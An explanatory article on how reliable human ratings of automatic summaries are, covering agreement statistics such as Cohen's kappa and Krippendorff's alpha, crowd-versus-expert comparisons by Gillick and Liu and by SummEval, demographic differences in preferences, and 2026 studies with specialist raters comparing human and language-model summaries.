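# How reliable human judgements of text summaries are, and the risks of relying on non-expert raters

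## What a judgement of a summary measures, and how agreement is calculated

Automatic summarisation means using a computer program to write a short text that carries the important content of a longer one. Researchers evaluate a program mainly by asking people to read and score its summaries. They use the same scores to check automatic metrics. ROUGE, the usual metric, counts the word sequences that a program's summary shares with one written by a person, and researchers trust it to the extent that it ranks summaries as people do. Since about 2019, researchers have also trained language models on people's choices between summaries of the same text. A flaw in the human judgements can therefore affect the ranking of systems, the assessment of metrics and the trained models.

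Many of these judgements come from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through an online platform, usually without any training in judging summaries. Whether their scores are good enough depends on what the scores are meant to measure and on calculations of agreement that are easy to misread.

### Why judging a summary takes so long

A news story has many good summaries, because two careful readers will pick somewhat different facts and word them differently. The US standards institute NIST allowed for this when it evaluated summarisation systems. NIST's *DUC 2007 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures* describes the procedure. For each topic, four assessors read the same 25 newswire articles and each wrote a model summary of about 250 words.

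A rater also can't tell from a summary alone whether it is accurate or leaves out the main point, so somebody has to read the source. Gillick and Liu (2010), in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, estimate how long this takes. For a topic with ten source documents, a judge needs about 25 minutes to read or skim them and 5 more to assess each 100-word summary, so comparing two systems takes 35 minutes per topic. Gillick and Liu recommend at least 30 topics because a system's output varies a lot from topic to topic. The total is 17.5 hours for one judge to compare two systems, which doesn't include a second judge to check the ratings.

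To reduce the reading, raters can be shown a reference summary, usually written by a person, instead of the source documents. They might then read a hundred words instead of ten articles, but they can only check a summary against what the reference includes. If the reference omits a true and important fact, that fact looks like padding or invention when it appears in the summary. False statements about anything the reference leaves out are also hard to catch. Gillick and Liu used this shortcut and noted that nobody had explored the bias it might introduce. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, still call the effect poorly understood. They cite Zhuang and colleagues, who found that people score a summary lower when they see a reference beside it, even if the reference is false. One argument for using references is that a rater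 without one has to compose a summary in their head before they can say what is missing.

### What raters score

Most studies split quality into dimensions. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, had people rate news summaries on four of them, with the source article on the screen:

- Coherence: do the sentences build on one another into an ordered whole, or do they form a heap of related facts?
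- Factual consistency: does the source support every statement in the summary?
- Fluency: is each sentence free of grammatical and formatting errors?
- Relevance: does the summary select the important content and leave out repetition and trivia?

A summary can do well on one of these dimensions and badly on another. In one of their examples, about a royal guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace, a program wrote that the incident "was caught on a manhole cover", which is grammatical but makes no sense. Another program got the facts right but ended a sentence with "camera camera camera". A rater can spot that repetition without reading the article. Factual consistency and relevance take more work to judge, because a rater has to know the source to score either one honestly.

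In some evaluations, raters also give a single score for overall quality. They then have to weigh content against readability, and unless the instructions specify the weights, each rater uses their own.

Studies can define even the same dimension differently. Dai and colleagues point out that one well-known definition of factual consistency excludes personal and social statements, while the definition in *SummEval* does not. If a summary includes a statement that is true but absent from the source, two raters who follow different guidelines could also disagree about it without either being wrong.

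A judgement can take the form of a rating or a comparison. A rating is a score for one summary on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5. A comparison is a choice of the best among two or more summaries of the same text. People use rating scales differently, so one person's 3 may be another's 4. Comparisons avoid that problem, and researchers generally expect them to improve agreement. But Gillick and Liu began with comparisons and gave them up, partly because a single worker would prefer summary y to x, z to y, and then x to z, which is inconsistent with any ranking. A comparison also doesn't record the reason for the choice. Dai and colleagues cite work in which people who simply ranked summaries followed consistent personal preferences, for instance about length.

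### Raters who agree and are wrong

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a judgement, with the same or other raters, gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which the judgement measures the quality the researcher wants to measure.

Raters can agree perfectly and all be wrong. Suppose an article reports that a company lost 40 million dollars, but a smoothly written summary states that it earned 40 million. Five raters skim the summary, skip the article, and each give 5 out of 5 for factual consistency. A sixth rater who worked the same way would agree. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) illustrates the problem with two observers of an event, who might share a prejudice and both be mistaken. If raters disagree, some of them are wrong or the guidelines don't suit the material. A researcher therefore needs reliability before claiming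 validity, but reliability alone doesn't establish validity.

Dai and colleagues describe two studies by Yixin Liu and colleagues (2023). In one, people scored summaries without seeing the source text, and in the other, people scored how well the summaries covered the source's important information. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.926, where 1 would be a perfect match. Summaries that read well may also tend to cover their sources well, or the people scoring coverage may have mostly scored how much they liked the text. An agreement statistic can't separate these explanations, because raters who all like the same text will agree under both.

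### Agreement between two raters

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items that two raters judge alike. Say two raters each accept or reject the same 100 summaries:

| | Rater B accepts | Rater B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A accepts | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Rater A rejects | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 80 + 5 = 85 of the 100 summaries, so agreement is 85%. But two people who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the summaries. Artstein and Poesio show that if two raters each put 95% of items in one category at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them, so two real raters with the same split and 90% agreement have done worse than chance. Chance agreement also depends on the number of categories. Two people guessing evenly will agree half the time with two categories and a third of the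 time with three.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa divides the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

To get the expected agreement, take how often each rater accepts and suppose that the two choose independently. Rater A accepts 88% and rater B accepts 87%, so both would accept 0.88 × 0.87 = 0.7656 of the summaries. Both would reject 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.0156. Expected agreement is the sum, 0.7812. Then

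kappa = (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812) = 0.0688 / 0.2188 ≈ 0.31

Computational linguists have often treated a coefficient of 0.67 as the minimum acceptable, so the 85% agreement here is poor. In the table, at least one rater rejected 20 of the summaries, but both rejected only 5 of those. The raters mostly agree about which summaries are good, so they are not much help if the purpose was to find bad ones.

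Kappa also depends on how the judgements are split between categories. If the 15 disagreements stay the same but the raters jointly accept 45 summaries and jointly reject 40, percentage agreement is still 85%, but kappa rises to about 0.70. Artstein and Poesio discuss this as the prevalence problem, in which high values are very hard to reach when most items fall in one category. So if nearly all the summaries in a study are accurate, a low kappa for factual consistency may come from the scarcity of errors as much as from careless raters. Kappa is much easier to interpret when a study reports the counts.

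### More raters, and scales with an order

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. For three or more, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which starts from the share of rater pairs who agree on each item. If two of three raters accept a summary and one rejects it, only one of the three pairs agrees, so that item's agreement is 1/3. Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement from all the raters' pooled judgements.

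In their ordinary form, both kappas treat every disagreement as equally bad. This suits a 1 to 5 scale poorly, because a 4 and a 5 are close to agreement and a 1 and a 5 are not. Krippendorff's alpha can count larger disagreements more heavily, because the researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two scores. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. For numerical ratings, the usual distance is the squared difference, which is 1 for scores of 4 and 5 and 16 for scores of 1 and 5.

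The choice of agreement statistic can change the result a great deal. Suppose one rater scores four summaries 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The raters never give the same score, and Cohen's kappa is −0.23. But they rank the summaries in the same order, with scores always one point apart, and alpha with squared differences is 0.71. Both figures are correct. Alpha is more useful to someone who wants to know which summary is best, and kappa is more useful to someone applying a rule such as "publish anything that scores 4 or more".

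Alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing data, as *Rating Roulette* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, explains. Crowd studies need this because a typical worker rates only a handful of summaries. But different distance measures give different alphas for the same data, so an alpha reported without its distance measure is hard to interpret.

### Single summaries and whole systems

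Agreement statistics show whether raters match one another. To compare two sets of scores, such as crowd workers' and experts', or a metric's and people's, researchers calculate a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that is high when the two sets rise and fall together. They can calculate it at two levels, which can give very different results.

In *SummEval*, 16 systems each summarised 100 articles. At system level, the researcher averages each system's scores over the 100 articles, then calculates one correlation across the 16 pairs of averages. At summary level, the researcher calculates a correlation across the 16 summaries of each article, then averages the 100 correlations.

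Averaging a system's ratings across articles removes much of the noise. If a rater scores one summary a point too high and the next a point too low, the system's average barely changes. Owczarzak and colleagues (2012), as summarised by Fabbri and colleagues, found that inconsistent annotation left system rankings largely intact but made summary-level rankings unstable. Ratings that are good enough to identify the better of two systems can therefore be useless for comparing two individual summaries. Adding raters reduces noise in much the same way as averaging across articles.

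Averaging does not remove errors that all raters share. If everybody rewards smooth prose over accuracy, a smooth but inaccurate system gains on every article, and more articles only make its undeserved lead look more certain. A high system-level correlation is also easy to get when the systems differ a lot. Dai and colleagues report that ROUGE ranks systems correctly when their ROUGE scores are far apart, but that its correlation with human judgement falls to nearly zero among systems about half a point apart, a typical improvement in recent papers.

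### Why experts became the yardstick

Researchers need a reference to judge whether a crowd worker's rating is wrong, and in this field they have usually used an expert's rating. This practice owes much to NIST, which ran the Document Understanding Conference (DUC) from 2001. Research groups submitted summaries of the same documents, and NIST's assessors judged them by hand for linguistic quality and for how well they answered the topic. In 2008 the work moved to the Text Analysis Conference (TAC). Dang and Owczarzak's *Overview of the TAC 2008 Update Summarization Task* describes the TAC track as a direct continuation of DUC and reports 71 submitted runs in that first year. Researchers went on to develop and test many of the current metrics on the shared, human-scored data from DUC and TAC.

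The assessors' scores are only assumed to be right. At TAC 2009, each summary received one score, from 1 to 10, from one of eight assessors. Gillick and Liu observe that this makes it impossible to calculate how far the assessors agreed with each other.

Studies also use "expert" to mean different things. NIST's experts were professional assessors. The three in *SummEval* had each written about summarisation research, one of them in an undergraduate thesis. Dai and colleagues note that most studies use the word for people with experience in summarisation or language processing, and argue that the people who write and read summaries should have more of a say. A linguist may be well placed to judge whether a pronoun is ambiguous but not what a doctor needs from a clinical note.

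### Crowd platforms and approval rates

Crowd work is appealing because expert time is expensive. Gillick and Liu spent $55 in total to have crowd workers re-rate eight TAC systems on 44 topics.

They used Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Amazon's *FAQs* describe as a marketplace for virtual tasks that need human intelligence. Fabbri and colleagues also recruited their crowd workers there. A requester posted small tasks at a fixed price each, workers picked the ones they wanted, and the requester then approved or rejected each piece of finished work. Workers were paid only for approved work. If the requester did nothing, the platform approved the work automatically after a delay the requester had set, according to Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work*. In 2026 Amazon announced that it would permanently close the 21-year-old marketplace on 30 September of that year, according to The Next Web's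 *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*.

A worker's approval rate is the share of their reviewed tasks that requesters approved. Requesters could restrict a task to workers with a minimum approval rate, a minimum number of approved tasks, or a location in particular countries. Gillick and Liu required an approval rate of 96%. Fabbri and colleagues required a rate of 97%, at least 10,000 approved tasks, and a location in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia.

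The approval rate used in these filters is a weak guide to whether somebody can judge a summary. A worker could reach 10,000 approvals by labelling photographs, and automatic approval means that unchecked work counts the same as good work. Careful workers can also have low rates. *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi, 2021) reports that some requesters reject work en masse when the results disappoint them, which lowers the rates of careful and careless workers alike.

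## Experts, crowd workers and other groups rating the same summaries

Researchers have tested whether crowd workers can replace experts by having both groups rate the same summaries and comparing the scores. Two of these comparisons, by Gillick and Liu and by Fabbri and colleagues, have had a lasting influence on whom researchers hire as raters. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), a study of how well language models can score summaries of opinions, cites both as reasons for hiring three master's students instead of crowd workers. Both comparisons found a gap between experts and crowd workers, but the published numbers show that Gillick and Liu's gap is narrower than the study's reputation suggests, and Fabbri and colleagues' gap is hard to interpret.

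### Gillick and Liu's experiment

Gillick and Liu chose eight systems from TAC 2009 that covered the full range of overall quality scores given by NIST's assessors. Research groups had submitted seven of them. The eighth was a lead baseline, which copied the opening sentences of the most recent of a topic's ten news articles, up to 100 words. The assessors had scored every summary for overall quality and for linguistic quality, which is roughly how well it reads.

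Each crowd task showed a worker one topic, a short description of what the summary should cover, two reference summaries by experts, and one system's summary. One topic was the news anchor Peter Jennings' lung cancer and its effects. The task never mentioned the source articles. The worker gave scores from 1 to 10 for overall quality, linguistic quality and information content. Gillick and Liu added the content score, which the TAC assessors did not give separately, to encourage workers to keep content apart from readability. Gillick and Liu also reworded the instructions several times after reading workers' feedback, mainly to stress that a good summary conveys the information in the references.

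Two workers scored each summary on each of the 44 topics, which made 704 tasks. At 7 cents a task plus Amazon's 10% commission, the total cost was $55. The average worker did just over five tasks, so around 140 people took part.

Gillick and Liu rejected any task that a worker finished in under 25 seconds, which removed nearly 30% of the work. The suspect tasks typically had the same score in every box, usually a 10. The cut-off was lenient. Two references and a summary run to about 300 words, so reading them in 25 seconds would mean reading more than 700 words a minute, and a worker who skimmed for 40 seconds would still have passed.

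Gillick and Liu also warned workers that they would reject scores far from other workers' average, and offered bonuses for good work. A warning like this gives workers a reason to guess the scores others will give, which should make them look more consistent than they are.

They had to reject more work when they paid 10 cents than when they paid 7. They explain that lower pay attracts people who care less about the money and are willing to take more time, although fewer people want the task. They don't report how much work they rejected at each rate, and rejection mostly reflected how fast people worked. This anecdotal result from Mechanical Turk in 2010 is a poor basis for setting pay.

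### How much the workers disagreed

When two workers scored the same summary, their scores differed by 2.4 points on average for overall quality and 2.2 for linguistic quality. These differences are not much smaller than the average of 3.3 points for two people picking whole numbers from 1 to 10 at random.

Only one expert assessor scored each summary, so Gillick and Liu could not measure agreement between experts. As a partial substitute, they checked how consistently an assessor scored identical summaries. The 4,576 summaries submitted to TAC 2009 included 226 pairs with identical text, and the same assessor had scored both summaries in each pair. The two overall scores matched in 119 pairs (53%), differed by one point in 92 and differed by two points in 15. For linguistic quality, the scores matched in 117 pairs and differed by three points in seven.

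When professional assessors scored the same summary twice, their overall scores differed almost half the time, though 93% of pairs were within a point. This test was easier than the workers' because it compared each assessor's scores with their own rather than with a stranger's. The assessor also scored every system on a topic and may have noticed the duplicates.

The workers differed in strictness too. Individual workers' average scores ranged from 1.0 to 9.5 (standard deviation 2.3), while the experts' averages ranged from 3.0 to 6.1 (standard deviation 1.0). Some of this difference arises because an average of five scores varies more than an average of dozens.

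Gillick and Liu then used regression to estimate how much of the variation in overall quality scores each factor could explain on its own:

| | Judges | Topics | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC experts | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Crowd workers | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Gillick and Liu conclude that variation in scores came mainly from topics for the experts and from the judges themselves for the crowd. The first two columns are weaker evidence for this than they look. At TAC, one expert scored all the systems on a given topic, so the 0.40 for topics also includes differences in the experts' strictness. A regression with many categories will also explain some variation by chance. With k categories and n random scores, the expected share is (k − 1)/(n − 1). Gillick and Liu kept one crowd rating per summary for this analysis, which leaves 352 scores. With 44 topics, the share expected by chance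 is 43/351 = 0.12, about the same as the crowd's 0.13. For a hundred workers, it would be 99/351 = 0.28, so a good part of the crowd's 0.44 may reflect only the number of workers.

The last column is the one that matters for ranking, and it is more dependable because chance accounts for only 0.02 when there are eight systems. Differences between systems explained 13% of the variation in the experts' scores and 5% in the crowd's, so a researcher needs many more crowd ratings to tell the systems apart.

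The way TAC assigned the work also gave the experts an advantage. The same expert scored every system on a topic, so a strict expert lowered all the scores together and the ranking stayed the same. Crowd workers chose their own tasks, so one system could get more than its share of lenient workers.

### One baseline and most of the mismatch

Gillick and Liu conclude that crowd workers are unlikely to match the experts' ranking of systems by overall quality. They base this on the averages below, which are shown with each system's rank in brackets.

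| System | Experts, overall | Crowd, overall | Experts, linguistic | Crowd, linguistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.16 (1) | 7.03 (2) | 5.64 (2) | 7.27 (2) |
| B | 4.84 (2) | 6.78 (3) | 5.27 (3) | 6.97 (3) |
| C | 4.50 (3) | 6.51 (4) | 4.93 (5) | 6.85 (4) |
| D | 4.20 (4) | 6.15 (6) | 4.09 (7) | 6.59 (5) |
| E | 3.91 (5) | 6.19 (5) | 4.70 (6) | 6.54 (6) |
| F (lead baseline) | 3.64 (6) | 7.06 (1) | 6.70 (1) | 7.78 (1) |
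| G | 3.57 (7) | 5.82 (7) | 3.43 (8) | 6.33 (7) |
| H | 3.20 (8) | 5.75 (8) | 5.23 (4) | 6.06 (8) |

Gillick and Liu don't report a rank correlation, but anyone can calculate one from these averages. Spearman's formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a system's two ranks and n is the number of systems. For overall quality, A, B and C each move by one place, D by two and F by five, while E, G and H stay put. The squared differences add up to 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 25 = 32, so ρ = 1 − 192/504 ≈ 0.62.

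System F, a fluent baseline that the crowd ranked first and the experts sixth, accounts for 25 of the 32 in the sum of squared rank differences. Without F, the two rankings differ only in the order of D and E, which the crowd had scored 0.04 apart. The sum falls to 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/336 ≈ 0.96. So a crowd that cost $55 put seven of the eight systems in almost exactly the experts' order, and much of its well-known failure to match the experts comes from F.

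These figures use raw averages, which don't account for which workers scored which system. Gillick and Liu also fitted a model that adjusts for this, and the crowd's order became F, A, B, C, E, G, D, H. The same calculation then gives about 0.55 with the baseline and 0.89 without it.

Rank correlations also don't show how uncertain each system's rank is. Eight systems make 28 pairs, enough that some differences will look significant by chance. Gillick and Liu therefore used Tukey's Honestly Significant Differences test, which adjusts for comparing many pairs at once. By a count of their published results, the experts' overall scores differed significantly for 13 of the 28 pairs, and the crowd's for 8. The crowd ranked F first, 0.03 ahead of A, but its scores for F didn't differ significantly from those for A, B or C. The experts scored F significantly below all three. The two groups therefore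 did disagree about F, although its exact rank is uncertain.

The 0.96 isn't very reassuring either, because the systems covered the full range of quality and so were easy to rank. Leaving F out helps to locate the problem but doesn't solve it, because an evaluation needs to catch fluent systems with poor content.

### Readability and overall quality

The baseline copied whole sentences in order from one of the ten news articles, so it read smoothly but could easily miss what the other nine reported. The other systems tended to pull sentences out of context. Both groups gave the baseline their highest score for linguistic quality, but the experts marked it down overall. Gillick and Liu suggest that readability matters more to amateur judges than to experts, or is at least easier for them to identify.

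The crowd workers seem to have formed one general impression of each summary and based all their scores on it. Their overall and linguistic rankings differ only in the order of D and E, and the rank correlation between them is 0.98, compared with 0.31 for the experts. The experts ranked system H fourth for linguistic quality and last overall, so they evidently thought it read well but covered the topic badly. The crowd ranked it last on both, and last on content too. If workers had simply scored readability and called it overall quality, they should have ranked H higher. Readability strongly shaped their impression of F, but something else shaped their impression of H.

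The crowd's ranking of the systems was closer to the experts' overall ranking when based on content scores (a correlation of 0.79) than on overall scores (0.62). F dropped from first on overall score to fourth on content, so the workers did notice that something was missing. This is only weak evidence, because C, D, E and F were within 0.09 of one another on content. Content was also the hardest thing for the crowd to score. Their content scores separated 6 of the 28 pairs of systems, compared with 12 for their linguistic scores.

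Lack of training is not the only possible explanation for these results. The workers had only two short references, each did a handful of tasks for pennies, and could pass the speed check without reading carefully. An expert working under the same conditions might also have rated F generously. Gillick and Liu suggest redesigning the task for non-experts. One option is the Pyramid method, in which judges check a summary for individual facts from the references. *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation* (2019) tests a simplified version with crowd workers. Another option is to have people answer questions from the summary. Whatever the task, Gillick and Liu advise researchers to check non-experts by having them score some summaries that experts have already scored. Later experiments in Berlin found much closer agreement between crowd workers and experts, so the 2010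 result does not hold for all crowdsourced ratings.

### Fabbri and colleagues' comparison

A decade later, Fabbri and colleagues cited Gillick and Liu's result as their reason for hiring experts as well as crowd workers. Five crowd workers and three experts scored each of the 1,600 summaries on the four dimensions described earlier. Both groups followed the same instructions and had the source article on screen. Showing the article removes the main weakness of the earlier design, which left it unclear whether the raters or the missing sources were to blame. Pay was also better, averaging $12 an hour.

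Fabbri and colleagues measured agreement with the version of Krippendorff's alpha for numerical scores. It was 0.49 among the crowd workers and 0.41 among the experts, and Fabbri and colleagues describe both as below an acceptable level. After the experts did a second round, their alpha was 0.71.

After the second round, alpha no longer measured agreement between independent ratings. Experts went back over the cases where scores were more than two points apart, and they could see their colleagues' scores. Fabbri and colleagues concede that this could pull scores towards the first-round average, and they asked the experts to stay critical. Large gaps also lower alpha the most, so revising a few of them can raise it a lot. The crowd workers had no second round. When both groups worked independently, the experts agreed with one another slightly less than the crowd workers did.

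There is still a good argument for the second round, because it lets an expert correct a mistake, such as overlooking a false statement that the other two caught. This works for factual consistency, which the experts can check against the article. It works less well for relevance and coherence, on which the experts still disagreed most after revising. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* describes a stricter version, in which the three students discussed their scores until no two differed by more than a point. Because this process required close agreement, a high alpha from it can't be evidence that the raters would have agreed by themselves.

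Fabbri and colleagues also averaged the experts' scores and the crowd workers' scores for each summary. The correlation between the two sets of averages was close to 0, so the crowd workers' scores were almost no help in predicting the experts'.

This result discredited the crowd scores more than the alphas did. *HaRiM+* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2022) tests a new metric on the expert scores alone and notes that other researchers using the data do the same. Ratings from three experts have thus become a standard test for metrics, and more recently for language models acting as judges. Dai and colleagues report that most of the recent efforts to build such benchmarks still rely on crowd workers, because this is a quick way to collect ratings.

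### How a crowd can agree with itself and not with experts

Although the correlation was 0, the crowd workers must have been responding to something, because random scoring would have given an alpha near 0, not 0.49.

An invented example with four summaries shows how both figures can be true. One summary is smooth and accurate, one smooth and inaccurate, one clumsy and accurate, and one clumsy and inaccurate. Five workers judge by smoothness and all give scores of 4, 4, 2 and 2, respectively. Three experts judge by accuracy and all give 5, 2, 5 and 2. Agreement within each group is perfect, but the correlation between the two groups' scores is 0.

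The published examples suggest that something like this happened. Fabbri and colleagues print three summaries of the story about the royal guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace, with each group's average scores. One is accurate and well written. The other two are the "manhole cover" and "camera camera camera" summaries described earlier.

| Summary | Raters | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Mean of the four |
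|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and well written | Experts | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| | Crowd | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| "Manhole cover" | Experts | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| | Crowd | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| "Camera camera camera" | Experts | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| | Crowd | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.1 |

The experts gave the manhole summary 2.0 for factual consistency and 4.7 for fluency, which fits a well-formed sentence that gets the facts wrong. The crowd gave it 3.4 for both. Compared with the accurate summary, the false statement lowered the crowd's factual consistency score by 0.4 points and barely lowered their average score.

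The repeated word had a larger effect, and the crowd's scores fell on every dimension. Their score for factual consistency dropped from 3.8 to 3.2, although the experts found no factual error in that summary. The workers seem to have let the repetition affect all their scores. A similar pattern appeared in 2010, when workers' overall and linguistic scores gave nearly the same ranking. Fabbri and colleagues also found that disagreement among crowd workers was similar on all four dimensions, and they suggest that an impression of overall quality was biasing the individual scores.

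The researchers picked the three summaries as illustrations, so these examples can't show how common the pattern is. The correlation may also make the crowd look worse than it was. The experts' scores varied little for fluency and for factual consistency, where most systems averaged above 4.8 out of 5. When nearly every summary scores close to 5, even careful raters' scores will correlate weakly with the experts'. But this explanation works poorly for coherence and relevance, where the experts' scores varied much more.

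The reference summaries may also have confused matters. Fabbri and colleagues included one in every set as a common point of comparison, but the experts gave them low average scores, 3.26 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance, because many were bullet points run together, with stray text from the news site. One reference about a footballer ended with an invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news. The experts gave it 2.3 for relevance, while the crowd gave it 4.4.

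The same experts rated a lead baseline much higher, with averages of 4.16 for coherence and 4.14 for relevance, close to the best systems. Journalists usually put the main facts first, so the opening of a story summarises that story well but is a poor summary of ten stories. Favouring lead baselines is therefore sound on this task, even though it is an error on TAC's.

Better recruitment doesn't necessarily close the gap between crowd workers and experts. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) screened Mechanical Turk workers. Those they selected agreed strongly with one another but matched experts less well than the researchers had hoped.

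### Differences between social groups

These comparisons assume that the experts are right when the groups disagree. Jørgensen and Søgaard (2021), in *Evaluation of Summarization Systems across Gender, Age, and Race*, reject that assumption and explicitly argue against Gillick and Liu. They argue that lay people give different scores partly because they belong to different social groups and want different things from a summary. If so, researchers should measure this variation, and a study that removes it by hiring a few similar experts will produce results that reflect one group's preferences.

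The study used the opening paragraphs of 975 English Wikipedia biographies, 700 of men and 275 of women. Two programs summarised each one by copying two or three sentences. TextRank, from 2004, picks sentences that are central in a network of similar sentences. MatchSum, from 2020, is a neural system that scored far higher on standard benchmarks. The participants were US Mechanical Turk workers who reported their gender and race, and also their age in the rating experiment.

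In the first experiment, participants picked the three most important sentences of a biography, and Jørgensen and Søgaard used ROUGE to measure how closely MatchSum's summaries matched these choices. The score was highest for white men (0.436), followed by white women (0.418), other women (0.371) and other men (0.347). A developer who tests a system against reference summaries from white men would therefore get a higher score than one who tests the same system against summaries from the other groups.

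In the second experiment, participants saw both programs' summaries and chose the one they preferred:

| Participants | Preferred TextRank | Preferred MatchSum |
|---|---|---|
| Women, 30 and over | 37.9% | 56.5% |
| Women under 30 | 48.1% | 45.4% |
| Men, 30 and over | 39.7% | 51.1% |
| Men under 30 | 39.6% | 53.1% |

Most groups chose the newer system. Young women narrowly chose the older one, TextRank, and so did Black participants under 30, by 49.0% to 43.1%. Jørgensen and Søgaard report both preferences as significant (p < 0.01), but the gaps seem too small for that. There were about 2,000 ratings in all, and if young women supplied 15% of them, as the overall shares of women and under-30s suggest, they favoured TextRank by only about eight ratings. The difference between young and older women is much larger, so the reported significance probably refers to the difference between age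 groups. The percentages for young Black participants could come from as few as 51 ratings, with 25 for TextRank, 22 for the newer system and 4 undecided. The table by race also lists identical figures, to the decimal, for white participants under and over 30, which looks like a copying error.

The likely reason for the preference is more persuasive than the statistical evidence for it. Jørgensen and Søgaard trained a simple classifier to predict participants' choices from features of the summaries. For the young women and young Black participants, the main predictors were whether the TextRank summary included the biography's first sentence and whether it contained a negation. TextRank used the first sentence in more than half of its summaries, about twice as often as MatchSum. The first sentence of a Wikipedia biography normally states who the person is, so readers have a good reason to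 want it in a summary. An evaluation that treats their choice as noise loses useful information about readers.

However, the study answers Gillick and Liu on only some kinds of disagreement. Both programs copied sentences from the source, so factual errors hardly came up. People can reasonably differ over which of two accurate extracts they prefer, but not over whether a camera or a manhole cover recorded a guard's fall. Social differences also don't explain a worker who gives ten out of ten to everything in under 25 seconds. To show that group membership accounts for much of the disagreement in a crowd, Jørgensen and Søgaard would need to show that people within a group agree more than people from different groups, which they don't report. They describe the work as a first attempt. Some groups were so small that for part of the analysis they had to sort everyone into white or other, and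 under or over 30.

The argument applies to expert panels. Three summarisation researchers can't represent the range of readers a system will have, and averaging their scores would hide any such differences among them.

### Subject specialists as raters

Two studies from 2026 used a different kind of expert, people who know the subject of the text. For *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) recruited ten academic headache physicians with an average of 21.9 years of medical experience. Each wrote a summary of 200 to 300 words, with citations, answering a clinical question such as how to treat cluster headache. Three language models answered the same ten questions using a program that searched the medical literature. Each physician then rated the four summaries for each of five questions they hadn't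 written about, without knowing who or what had written them. The 200 ratings took more than 120 hours, or about 36 minutes each.

For correctness, completeness and conciseness, the physicians started from 10 and took off a point for each flaw. They scored usefulness directly.

| Written by | Correctness | Completeness | Conciseness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache specialist | 9.14 | 8.86 | 9.52 | 8.14 |
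| Sonnet | 9.12 | 8.40 | 9.52 | 7.34 |
| GPT-4o | 8.16 | 8.26 | 8.76 | 6.60 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.56 | 7.86 | 8.48 | 6.12 |

The specialist's summary was the favourite in 26 of 50 judgements, compared with the 12 or 13 expected by chance. The specialists and Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, did not differ significantly on any of the four scores, although usefulness came close (p = 0.057). These p-values are approximate because the tests treat the 50 scores in each row as independent, although the same ten people and ten questions recur. The models' summaries also date from early 2025.

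The physicians correctly identified the summary a colleague had written in 32 of 50 judgements, so blinding was only partial and some of them may have favoured writing they recognised as a colleague's. But their comments suggest that they were reading for content. They wanted drug doses, major trials, current guidelines and a sense of how a clinician would weigh the options. One praised a summary's information but found it choppy and hard to read. Another guessed correctly which summary a person had written but thought GPT-4o's might be more useful because it gave dose ranges. A crowd worker would have trouble judging the quality of the medical information or the usefulness of the dose ranges.

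Lozano and colleagues don't report a statistic for agreement between the specialists, though they could have calculated one because five specialists rated every summary. They do give variances, and for usefulness these correspond to standard deviations of 2.0 to 2.3 on a ten-point scale. This spread mixes differences between raters with differences between questions, so it doesn't show how well the specialists agreed. Their comments point to some disagreement. One physician objected to three citations for a single statement, and another objected to a run of facts from a single source. Lozano and colleagues kept to one medical specialty because they had seen low agreement among clinicians in earlier work.

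*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five kinds of text: Chinese novels, science papers, news, recorded research talks and European Union law. Liu and colleagues recruited one specialist with a doctorate for each kind of text, but each specialist rated only 20 sample documents. The published ratings come from crowd workers on Prolific, whom Liu and colleagues tested against these samples. Workers qualified if their scores correlated with the specialist's at 0.65 or more on every dimension, and 167 of the 787 who tried passed.

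These workers ranked the human summary above the model's in 66% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. On a five-point scale, they scored human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and factual consistency, but scored GPT-5.4 and Claude 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence. They preferred the human summaries even though they thought some of the models' summaries read better, which is the reverse of what the 2010 crowd did with the lead baseline.

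Liu and colleagues argue that earlier studies favoured language models because they asked only for an overall preference, which let raters judge summaries by fluency instead of content. But the workers in their own study also ranked the summaries overall, and they favoured the human-written ones. Scoring content and coherence separately may have made these workers think harder before ranking, or the entry test may have selected people who already cared most about content.

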